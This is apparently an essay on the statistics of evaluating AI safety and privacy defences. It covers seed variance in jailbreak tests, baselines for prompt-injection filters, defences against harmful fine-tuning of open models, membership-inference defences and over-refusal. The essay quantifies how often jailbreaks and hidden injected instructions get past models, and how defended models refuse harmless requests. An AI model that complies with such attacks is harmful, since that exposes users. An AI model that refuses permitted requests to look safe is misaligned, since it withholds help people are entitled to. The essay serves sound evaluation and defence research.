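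The variation comes in layers. Suppose a researcher takes B pretrained models, trains the defence D times on each, and evaluates every result with S sets of sampled outputs. If σ_B, σ_D and σ_S are the standard deviations that the three layers add, the variance of the overall average is

σ_B²/B + σ_D²/(BD) + σ_S²/(BDS).

Evaluating one defended model a hundred times (B = D = 1, S = 100) shrinks only the last term. The other two terms stay at full size and can't be estimated from the hundred scores, which all come from the same pretrained model and the same training run of the defence.

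### New samples from the same model

Sampled outputs take the least compute to vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

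| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 18.4 |

Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word and the seed should make no difference. The variation is probably due to rounding on the graphics processor. The judge also causes some of the label changes. It gave mixed labels in nine of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical, so the judge alone caused at least nine of that model's 81 changed labels at temperature 0. Using three labels instead of two adds further changes. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests with any label change across all 20 combinations of temperature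 and seed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

These changes matter most when someone compares individual requests. If each request gets one answer before the defence and one after, some requests will switch from compliance to refusal by chance, and those switches will be counted as a benefit of the defence. For Llama at temperature 1.0, a single answer agreed with the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time, and this figure is inflated because the single answer was one of the five.

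The average over all requests varies far less between seeds. If 23.6% of the 876 requests were as uncertain as a coin toss and the rest were completely fixed, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points between seeds. An error bar from five output seeds will therefore nearly always look small, however much retraining would change the defence.

Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. That advice suits a tester who wants the majority label, but an attacker doesn't need a majority. At least one of the 20 answers fully complied in 454 pairs of model and request, about 13% of the total. Among those pairs, the median expected number of tries before a success was two. A defence evaluation should record the share of successful answers for each request, because a request that succeeds 8 times in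 20 would still get the majority label "refuses".

### New runs of the model underneath

Pretraining is the most expensive part to vary, and most evaluations use one checkpoint (one saved set of a model's weights). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested what a new pretraining run would change. They started from a public collection of 1-billion-parameter models, with three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes (a recipe is a set of training texts with its own filtering and mixing). They gave every model the same safety training with two post-training seeds, producing 150 models.

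Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers computed the share of answers that weren't refusals, and they correlated these shares between pairs of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each share, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they first estimated how reliable each model's shares were by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. They then divided each pair's correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities.

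| What two models share | Correlation (95% interval) | If a prompt works at least nine times in ten on one model, how often it does so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 (0.982 to 0.985) | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 (0.804 to 0.817) | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 (0.766 to 0.788) | 58.7% |

Most of the drop comes with the new pretraining run. Changing the training data as well makes little further difference to *which* prompts break a model.

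Chang and colleagues split the variance in how often models break, measured by their average non-refusal rates, into three parts. The data recipe accounts for 49% (interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide, but if the central figures are about right, the post-training seed accounts for only 19/(32 + 19), or 37%, of the variance between models with the same recipe. Repeating the safety training many times on one checkpoint would then give a standard deviation about 0.6 times as large as varying both the pretraining run and the post-training seed.

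Chang and colleagues didn't compare models with and without an added defence, so their figures don't show how much a defence's benefit varies between pretraining runs. If the defended and undefended systems share a checkpoint, much of the difference in overall level between runs should cancel. Differences in which attacks work best are less likely to cancel. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed the order 25.3% of the time, against 2.2% for a new post-training seed. A developer who builds a defence around the attacks that worked best on one checkpoint may be fixing weaknesses that the next checkpoint doesn't have.

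A test on one checkpoint is still useful. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe. A company that deploys a single checkpoint mostly wants to know about that checkpoint, but it needs a new test when it pretrains a replacement, even if the data and safety training stay the same.

The effect of sharing a pretraining run may be smaller than the headline correlations imply, because the judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which a human audit lowered to 27.8%. On the four models whose answers the researchers labelled by hand, sharing a pretraining run still raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels. The largest models in the study also have only 1 billion parameters, although the gap between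 shared and separate pretraining runs was at least as big at 150 and 300 million as at 1 billion.

Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. After safety training, the three versions correlated at 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that share a run. Tiny differences in arithmetic had apparently grown, over 100 billion tokens, into almost as much variation as a new seed produces. Recording the seed of a long training run is therefore not enough to recreate the model, which requires the saved weights.

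The pretraining run isn't necessarily the largest source of variation in every task. Chang and colleagues mention earlier experiments with BERT, a small language model, in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed. *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the variation between runs to the order of the training data.

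Such variation can be larger than the benefit of a fairness intervention. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained 22 bias-reduction methods and five baselines, and found that fairness scores differed by up to 12.6% between runs with identical settings and seeds. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues trained many models on resampled data. Once they allowed for predictions that changed arbitrarily from model to model, baselines with no intervention looked close to fair on most of the standard fairness datasets.

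### A ranking that held for one seed in three

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, study models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can fine-tune such a model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The paper's defence BECON and an older one, RepNoise, both alter the model before release to make this fine-tuning less effective. The harmful score is the share of 699 malicious questions for which a moderation model flags the fine-tuned model's answer, so lower is better.

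The researchers used one seed in the main comparison to save computing time. They reran two of the attack settings in which RepNoise beat BECON, this time with three seeds. In one, the attacker trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the harmful examples, and in the other, the attacker used a higher learning rate, which makes the training steps larger.

| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean ± standard deviation |
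|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

RepNoise comes out ahead only with the first seed, which is the one used in the main comparison. An ordinary error bar, which treats the 699 questions as the only source of uncertainty, would not have shown this. RepNoise's 15.74% at 20 epochs would have a 95% interval of about 13% to 18%, but the next two seeds gave 44% and 37%.

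Three seeds don't establish the opposite ranking either. BECON's average lead of 6.8 points at 20 epochs has a Welch confidence interval of roughly −29 to 43 points, and at the higher learning rate the averages are nearly equal. There is better evidence that BECON and RepNoise differ in consistency. An F-test, which compares two variances, gives a p-value of about 0.02 at 20 epochs even with three runs each, but it assumes normally distributed scores, and RepNoise's don't look normal.

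How much the inconsistency matters depends on its source, but Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether the new seeds changed the training of the defence, the attacker's fine-tuning or both. If RepNoise sometimes trains badly, a developer can train several versions, test them and release a good one. If the variation comes from the attacker's fine-tuning, the attacker can repeat it and keep the most harmful result, so 44% summarises RepNoise better than its mean of 32%.

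Nguyen and colleagues reran two settings in which their own method had lost, but not two others in which it had lost (50 epochs, and a still higher learning rate) or any in which it had won. Rerunning only losses corrects for unlucky seeds but not for lucky ones. This probably did little harm here, because the first seed seems to have favoured RepNoise, but if done routinely it will make almost any new method look better than it is.

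### Margins above and within the noise

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used repeated training runs to decide which of their claims to keep. DACE trains two language models against each other, one inventing attacks and the other learning to resist them. The researchers compared it with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same kind. They trained both methods with three seeds, always starting from the same released model, and compared each difference between the averages with the larger of the two standard deviations.

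| Test | MAGIC, mean | DACE, mean | Difference | Larger standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of adversarial prompts (WildJailbreak) | 19.7% | 6.9% | 12.83 points | 1.55 points |
| Quality of ordinary answers (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 33.2% | 36.0% | 2.78 points | 1.12 points |
| Compliance with harmless requests (XSTest) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 0.03 points | 0.49 points |

Yu and colleagues treat the gain on adversarial prompts as real and the difference on harmless requests as noise. They rightly claim only that DACE preserves compliance. They call the AlpacaEval gain real, but say it is the smallest gain they rely on.

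Comparing a gain with the standard deviation across seeds requires a cut-off. With three seeds per method, a difference has to be about two to two and a half times the larger standard deviation before its 95% Welch interval excludes zero. The gain on adversarial prompts is well above this cut-off, with an interval of about 10 to 16 points. The AlpacaEval gain is only just above it, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 points, and correcting for the number of tests in the study would probably widen that interval to include zero.

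All three seeds started from one released model with 7 billion parameters, so they cover the training of the defence but nothing before it. The researchers didn't repeat the runs on their two other models, and their results against automated attackers that were not used to train the defence come from single runs. They disclose all this. On adversarial prompts, the three DACE runs scored 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6%, and the main table reports the middle score rather than the best.

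### Choosing seeds and showing the runs

An experiment needs to vary whatever its claim generalises over. The claim "This assistant is safer with our filter" concerns one system, so testing it requires new samples and new attempts by the attacker. Testing "Our training method makes models safer" requires retraining the defence on several base models. Five output seeds would support the claim about the assistant but would barely test the claim about the method.

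The defended and undefended systems should get the same seeds, so that both face the same data split, planted examples and starting points for the attack, and the random variation they share cancels in the difference. Using the same seed number doesn't guarantee this, because a defence that makes a few extra random draws will shift every later draw in the program. Giving each source of randomness its own seed avoids the problem. For pretraining, the two systems have to start from the same saved weights, because Chang and colleagues found that even an exact repeat drifts away from the original run.

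With fewer than about ten runs, it's best to print every score. None of the three runs behind RepNoise's 32.33 ± 14.84 scored within four points of the mean, although the summary suggests a cluster around 32. A few seeds may also miss an occasional training failure. If one training run in ten goes badly, five seeds will all look fine 59% of the time.

Picking the best run inflates the benefit by a predictable amount. If a defence does nothing and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five defended runs will beat the average undefended run by 5.8 points, on average. A developer may reasonably train five versions and deploy the best, but then the selection is part of the method. The developer should choose the best version with one set of prompts, report its score on another, and do the same with five undefended versions.

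An accurate summary of the DACE results would read something like "In three training runs of the defence on one released model, 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6% of adversarial prompts succeeded, compared with 70.1% in a single evaluation of the undefended model."

### When more seeds cost too much

The usual objection to running enough seeds is that nobody has the resources, and that's often true. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. This isn't a defence, but the same statistics apply. One of their training recipes scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on three seeds. They calculated that, with that much noise, detecting their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% probability would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Neither was feasible for them. Pretraining takes far more compute.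 Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

Skipping the repeats can also waste far more time than two extra runs would take. Before they tried a second seed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks blaming their flat scores on the training data, and built five more datasets to fix it. All the differences they had been interpreting were smaller than the 7.7-point difference between two seeds.

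A researcher can test a defence on several pretraining runs without paying for any pretraining, because public collections of repeated runs already exist and Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models at all three sizes. This is only a partial remedy, because the models are small and the benefit might vary less among large ones. Still, wide variation among the small models would be a reason to doubt a result from a single large checkpoint.

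A researcher who can do only five runs can also change several parts in each one (the split, the initial weights, the attack's starting point) instead of holding all but one fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that randomising more sources in this way came closer to the ideal estimate while using about one fifty-first of the computation that the ideal estimate requires. The researcher can't trace the resulting spread to any one source, so this method is suitable for testing whether the defence works but not for finding out why it sometimes fails.

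If a large table of results takes too much compute to repeat in full, the researcher can rerun a few entries, chosen either at random or before seeing any scores, so that wins and losses get the same scrutiny. If even that is impractical, the researcher can narrow the claim to match the runs. A single run supports a claim about one trained model under one attack.

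## Re-comparisons that change the baseline

Extra seeds make a comparison more precise, but they don't fix a badly chosen baseline. A defence can beat the undefended model in all fifty runs even if any extra training would have had the same effect or a better defence already exists. Several groups have checked for this by keeping the defence and changing the baseline.

### One filter, four baselines

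The hypothetical document filter cuts the success rate of hidden instructions from 40% to 10%. Suppose it also cuts utility, measured as the share of harmless questions the assistant answers correctly, from 90% to 80%. A tester could compare the filter with any of four baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Baseline's ASR | Filter's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Does the package do anything? | 40% | 30 points |
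| Matched control: the same rewriting, with no order to remove commands | Is it the active ingredient? | 15% | 5 points |
| Trivial defence: refusing at random until utility is 80% | Is it more than lost utility? | 35.6% | 25.6 points |
| Best existing defence, tuned to 80% utility | Is it worth adopting? | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

The matched control's 15% is the figure assumed when the filter was first mentioned. The trivial defence refuses one request in nine at random, which lowers both utility and ASR by one ninth. Utility falls from 90% to 80%, and ASR from 40% to 35.6%. The filter lowers utility by the same amount but stops far more attacks, so it does more than refuse requests at random.

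The last row takes more work because many defences have a setting that trades utility for safety. Suppose the best existing filter has an adjustable strictness setting.

| Strictness | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 90% | 40% |
| Low | 88% | 28% |
| Medium | 84% | 16% |
| High | 78% | 8% |
| Maximum | 70% | 5% |

These pairs form a trade-off curve when plotted. If the new filter's developers compare it with the old one at low strictness, they can report an ASR of 10% against 28%. If they choose maximum strictness instead, they can report 80% utility against 70%. Both statements would be true, but neither would show that the new filter is better.

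No setting of the old filter gives exactly 80% utility, but the tester can interpolate. A utility of 80% lies two thirds of the way from medium to high strictness, so the interpolated ASR is two thirds of the way from 16% to 8%, or 10.7%. The old filter could reach this point by applying high strictness to a random two thirds of documents and medium strictness to the rest. However, an attacker with several tries would benefit from the documents that get the medium setting. The tester could instead fix the ASR. At an ASR of 10%, the old filter's utility is 79.5%, half a point below the new one's. With 200 documents, each ASR has a standard error of about two points, so this test can't tell which filter is better.

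If one defence is better on both measures, no curve is needed to compare them. In the PIArena results described earlier, PISanitizer had higher utility and lower ASR than SecAlign++, although both defences look excellent compared with the undefended model.

### Five privacy defences and a retuned rival

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences against membership inference on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. All five are empirical defences, meaning that the evidence for them comes from attacks that failed and not from a proof:

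- HAMP trains a model to be less confident and then randomises the confidence scores it gives out.
- RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model each image using only those that never saw it.
- DFKD teaches the final model with synthetic images.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) learns most of what it needs from images without labels. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

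Such defences are usually compared with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which trains a model in small steps. At each step, it limits (clips) the influence of every training example and adds random noise. One can calculate ε, a bound on how much any single example can affect the trained model, from the amount of noise and the number of steps. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

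None of the earlier evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues attribute such weak baselines to researchers often using the original DP-SGD algorithm without later improvements and requiring a moderately strong guarantee, typically an ε of 8 or less. Nobody yet knows how to combine such a guarantee with high accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a new defence with 88% accuracy seems to offer accuracy that DP-SGD can't.

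For every method, Aerni and colleagues looked for the most private settings that still gave at least 88% accuracy. For DP-SGD, they used recent training techniques and much less noise. They also tuned a second version of DP-SGD to 91% accuracy and a third towards 92%. For each method, they trained 64 models and counted how many training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other images. One test applied LiRA, a standard attack, to ordinary images. Because averages hide the people most at risk, a second test used images chosen to be especially easy to identify. This test also adapted the attack to the defence where necessary.

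| Method | Accuracy | Identified, ordinary images | Identified, vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, tuned to 88% | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, tuned to 91% | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, pushed towards 92% | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
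| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

(The accuracies come from the models in the test on vulnerable images.)

All five defences show a benefit over the undefended model, but even the most private of them, HAMP, leaks ten times as much as DP-SGD at the same accuracy.

Aerni and colleagues changed both the baseline and the attack, and the column for ordinary images helps to separate their effects. The 88% DP-SGD model leaks least on those images too, at about a third of HAMP's rate. A properly tuned baseline would therefore have reversed the verdict on HAMP, RelaxLoss and both versions of SSL, even under the standard attack. DFKD, however, leaks less on ordinary images than either of the more accurate DP-SGD models, and falls to second worst of the six systems only in the test on vulnerable images.

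DP-SGD also leads only up to about 91% accuracy. When tuned for accuracy closer to 92%, it leaked more than SELENA and was less accurate. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a defence which lets an attacker identify more than half of the vulnerable images is unsuitable for critical applications anyway.

### Why a baseline without a guarantee is fair

The retuned DP-SGD models have an ε in the thousands or, at 91% accuracy, above 100 million. An ε that large gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so calling these models DP-SGD can seem odd.

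The objection is mostly unconvincing because the usual guarantee provides little protection on this test. Ignoring a tiny correction term, an ε guarantee limits the rate of correct identifications to e^ε times the rate of false ones. With a false rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits correct identifications to 0.27%. At an ε of 6.9, the multiplier is about 1,000 and the limit is about 100%. The "moderate" guarantee of ε = 8 in many earlier baselines therefore ruled out almost nothing at this false rate, although those models lost much of their accuracy to obtain it.

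Retuned DP-SGD no longer guarantees that future attacks can't do much better, but the five empirical defences have no such guarantee either. Requiring one only from DP-SGD would handicap it in a comparison of measured leakage. Compute doesn't rule it out either, since Aerni and colleagues found that it needs about as much as the most efficient of the five.

A better objection is that the methods did not receive equal effort. Aerni and colleagues trained DP-SGD with the best recent techniques, but for the other methods they adjusted at most the settings that control privacy and otherwise followed the original recipes. They therefore trained HAMP and RelaxLoss without data augmentation (randomly shifted or flipped copies of images), which usually improves accuracy and reduces overfitting. This difference may explain some of DP-SGD's lead. Augmentation seems very unlikely to close a tenfold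 gap, but the researchers tested only one dataset, and a fair comparison would tune every method equally.

### Later work, and a weak undefended model

Later experiments support treating DP-SGD as an ordinary empirical defence. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of noise. At an ε of about 6 to 9, all four attacks in the study perform close to random guessing, even though the formal bound allows far more leakage. The study's baseline also clips each example's gradient but adds no noise, so any difference from it must come from the noise.

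*DIME* (2026) extends the comparison to diffusion models, which generate images. The baseline has the same architecture, training recipe and number of epochs as the defended models, but doesn't use DP-SGD. At ε values of 1, 4 and 10, all five attacks fell to near chance. Attacks would also be near chance against a model that had learned nothing, so deciding whether to adopt DP-SGD here would also require measuring image quality at each ε.

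*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that protects only the examples that need it. The defence identifies vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, then obscures them with extra noise and lower weights in training. Brännvall and colleagues report at least a tenfold reduction in privacy risk with no significant loss of accuracy. DP-SGD tuned to 91% accuracy achieved a similar reduction, cutting identifications of vulnerable images from 100% to 9.5%, but it lost three points of accuracy. The newer method's advantage would therefore be its accuracy, which a direct comparison would have to confirm.

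The undefended model can be a weak baseline too. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) first trained CIFAR-10 models as earlier attack studies had. These models were badly overconfident. Their loss, the penalty that training minimises, was 71 times higher on new images than on training images. The researchers then added ordinary measures against overfitting, such as more varied augmentation and stronger regularisation, which any careful developer might use just to improve accuracy.

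| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |

A privacy defence with the same result could be reported as cutting leakage by 73% with no loss of accuracy, yet it would be no better than good ordinary training. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where identifications fell from 15.8% to 3.1% and accuracy fell by about one point. On a traffic-sign dataset, the undefended model leaked only 0.3% to begin with, so a defence would have had almost no leakage to reduce.

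Jebreel and colleagues show that "undefended" is too vague a description of a baseline. A fair no-defence baseline is the model a competent developer would have trained without the defence, and that model needs tuning too. Their results are averages over ordinary images, so they don't show that good training protects the most exposed people.

### Fine-tuning as a matched control

Many defences for language models work by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour whatever data is used. Comparing the defended model with the original therefore can't separate the effect of the defence from the effect of further training in general.

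Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they studied the side effects of defences in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They measured how 32 defended models had changed on risks that the defences didn't target, and 77.1% of 166 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. For four of the increases in risk, they built a control by fine-tuning the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each control used the same learning rate, number of training steps and batch size as its defence, and broadly the same trainable weights.

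| Defence and model | Risk that rose | Change with defence | Change with mathematics control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 3.2 1B | Following harmful instructions | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias, Llama 3.1 8B | Departing from human judgements about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Unbias, Llama 3.2 1B | Departing from human judgements about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Task Vector, Gemma 2 2B | Following harmful instructions | +56.3% | +19.9% |

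NPO is meant to make a model unlearn private information, and Unbias and Task Vector are meant to reduce social bias. The percentages are relative changes. Gemma, for example, followed 19.0% of harmful instructions before the defence, 29.7% after it, and about 23% after the mathematics training.

In the first two cases, the control moved the risk in the opposite direction, so generic fine-tuning can't explain the increase. In the other two, the increase is only partly specific to the defence. Mathematics training alone reproduced about a third of Task Vector's increase. For Unbias on the smaller Llama model, the control accounts for between a quarter and a half of the increase, depending on which published figures are used. The reported relative change is 10.1%, but the absolute scores of 0.32 and 0.38 imply a rise of about 18%.

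Meng and colleagues reasonably conclude that generic fine-tuning doesn't fully account for the four effects. Their evidence doesn't justify extending this conclusion to their other comparisons, because they picked these cases for their increased risk. Their significance tests also cover only the random sampling of answers, so a retrained defence or control might behave differently.

The controls also match the defences better in the amount of training than in the kind. Mathematics problems don't resemble the text that a bias defence trains on, and NPO trains a model to avoid certain answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to produce them. A closer control for NPO would use the same procedure to make the model unlearn harmless facts. Only a control like that could show whether it matters that the unlearned text is private.

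These four controls tested for side effects, but the same design works for benefits. A researcher can test the control model for the risk that the defence targets, then subtract the control's improvement from the defence's. If training on mathematics lowers the ASR by 10 points and the defence lowers it by 12, most of the benefit has little to do with the defence's design.

Meng and colleagues also used a matched control inside the models. They identified neurons that seemed to link the targeted risk to the side effect and reset them to their original activity. For Unbias on the smaller Llama model, this reversed 30.5% of the change in a measure of the side effect. Resetting the same number of other neurons, from the same layers and with similar activity, reversed none of it. In one of the seven cases they examined, however, the selected neurons reversed 27.5% and the control neurons 9.0%,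 a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Recovering the undefended model in fairness research

A further difficulty with fairness methods is that each may build on a different underlying model. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) examined methods for equalising error rates between groups of people. These methods aim for equalised odds, which means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The violation of equalised odds is the largest gap in either rate between any two groups.

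The simplest method is postprocessing, which leaves a trained model unchanged and chooses a separate cut-off score for each group. Hundreds of later papers reported improvements on it, but Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in such comparisons. The newer methods often started from a more accurate model. They also usually left some gap between the groups, while researchers applied postprocessing strictly enough to remove the gap, which lowers accuracy. In the two-filter example, this is like testing the filters on different assistants and setting the older filter to maximum strictness.

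Cruz and Hardt solve this by running postprocessing backwards, which they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This recovers an undefended version of the same model. They can then compare the undefended versions of two methods directly, or postprocess both to the same permitted gap between groups.

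They tried this on five prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and postprocessed it to every level of fairness violation. On all five tasks it matched or beat every other model at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. Further scenarios, including a medical survey, brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result.

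On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing better predictions, not by achieving a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. One possible reason is extra computation, since some fairness methods take much longer to train than the plain algorithm, in one case about ten times as long. A matched control would give the plain algorithm the same computing time.

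The finding covers tables of data, and Cruz and Hardt don't claim that it holds for images or text. Theory supports it, because postprocessing is provably close to optimal when the underlying predictions are close to the best possible, and standard algorithms probably come near that on census data. But postprocessing requires each person's group when making a decision, which an organisation may not know or be allowed to use. A different method could still be the best available to such an organisation, even if it performs worse in this comparison.

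Weak baselines have also led to overstated progress outside research on defences. Cruz and Hardt cite earlier studies that found this in search engines, recommender systems, image generators and metric learning.

### Refusing more

The easiest way for a chatbot to look safer is to refuse more often. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should always measure safety together with over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. It finds that many papers on defences report only tests of general capability, such as exam questions. A model that refuses to explain how to pop a balloon with a knife can still do as well on these tests as it did before.

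In measurements by Meng and colleagues, NPO reduced the share of harmful instructions that Gemma 2 2B followed from 19.0% to 16.0%, and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.07 points. But the share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, so it answered about 8% fewer of them. If it had refused a random 8% of everything it used to answer, it would have followed 17.4% of the harmful instructions. Indiscriminate refusal could therefore account for about half of the reduction. This estimate is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different test sets.

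Measuring over-refusal takes little compute because it needs only one answer per harmless prompt. By contrast, Beyer and colleagues calculate that one common attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each harmful prompt. Finding good test prompts is harder. The clearest set, XSTest, is small, and some larger sets contain requests that a developer might want the model to refuse. In one, a user who claims to be studying the warning signs of phishing asks for a realistic phishing email. If a test set includes many such requests, some of the measured over-refusal will be correct behaviour.

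Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate, unless one attack is better in every respect. Similarly, a tester can adjust two defences until they refuse the same share of harmless prompts, then compare how often attacks succeed against each. If only one defence is adjustable, the tester can tune it to match the other. Publishing the full curve of attack success rate against refusal rate is better still, because another operator may tolerate a different amount of refusal.

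### The case for the simplest baseline

All these stronger comparisons take a lot of computing and effort. Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models for each method, and Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 in total. Beyer and colleagues point out that researchers often have to rerun every rival defence themselves, because published results use different prompts and settings. Somebody also has to judge which existing defence is the best, how much tuning it deserves and what level of utility to match, and a developer with a product to promote can make each of those choices in its own favour.

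A no-defence baseline needs only a second run with the defence switched off. For an operator with a system already in service, "undefended" clearly means the system people are using now. The operator must first decide whether to switch the filter on, and the right evidence for that decision is the fall from 40% to 10%, together with the fall in utility from 90% to 80%. The filter still protects users even if the rewriting produces most of the benefit. A matched control matters later, when someone asks whether a simpler and cheaper rewriting step would do.

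The other baselines are also hard to interpret without the undefended score. If Aerni and colleagues had listed only the defences, readers could have ranked them but could not have known that an attacker identifies every vulnerable image when there is no defence, or that even the most accurate defence lowers accuracy by about a point.

The wording of a claim should match the baseline used. "The filter reduces successful injections" requires only a comparison with the undefended system. "Removing commands reduces successful injections" requires the matched control, and "our filter outperforms existing ones" requires a well-tuned rival at equal utility. A fair summary for HAMP would be "At 88% accuracy with HAMP, an attacker identified 28.5% of vulnerable training images, compared with 2.7% for DP-SGD at the same accuracy and 100% for an undefended model with 94% accuracy."

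## Published tables in which the undefended model has no score

Some tables print a dash in place of the undefended model's score, so readers cannot subtract it from the defended score. The dash may mean that no such number exists, that the researchers thought it too obvious to print, or that nobody ran the test. A results table for the invented document filter could have an empty cell for any of five reasons.

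| Why the cell is empty | Missing figure for the assistant without a filter | What to report instead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the defence has the part that the metric describes | Share of hidden instructions that the filter detects | Share of harmless documents that the filter flags |
| The value follows by construction | Share of harmless documents wrongly flagged | "0%, by construction" |
| The metric needs a setting that the baseline row lacks | ASR, in a table with a row for each number of tries | Undefended ASR at every number of tries |
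| Nobody ran the test | Utility | The missing run |
| The baseline is zero or at its limit | Relative change in a rate that was already 0% | The absolute rates alone |

A dash should not be read as zero, because the defence's entire score would then count as a gain. An average gain over several metrics should include only those with a usable baseline, and the others should be listed separately.

### Measurements of something only the defence has

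A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own work. In one common scheme for text, a secret key determines which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens (words or parts of words). A detector with the key counts the green tokens. An unmarked passage of 256 tokens should contain about 64, give or take 7, so a passage with 100 almost certainly has the watermark.

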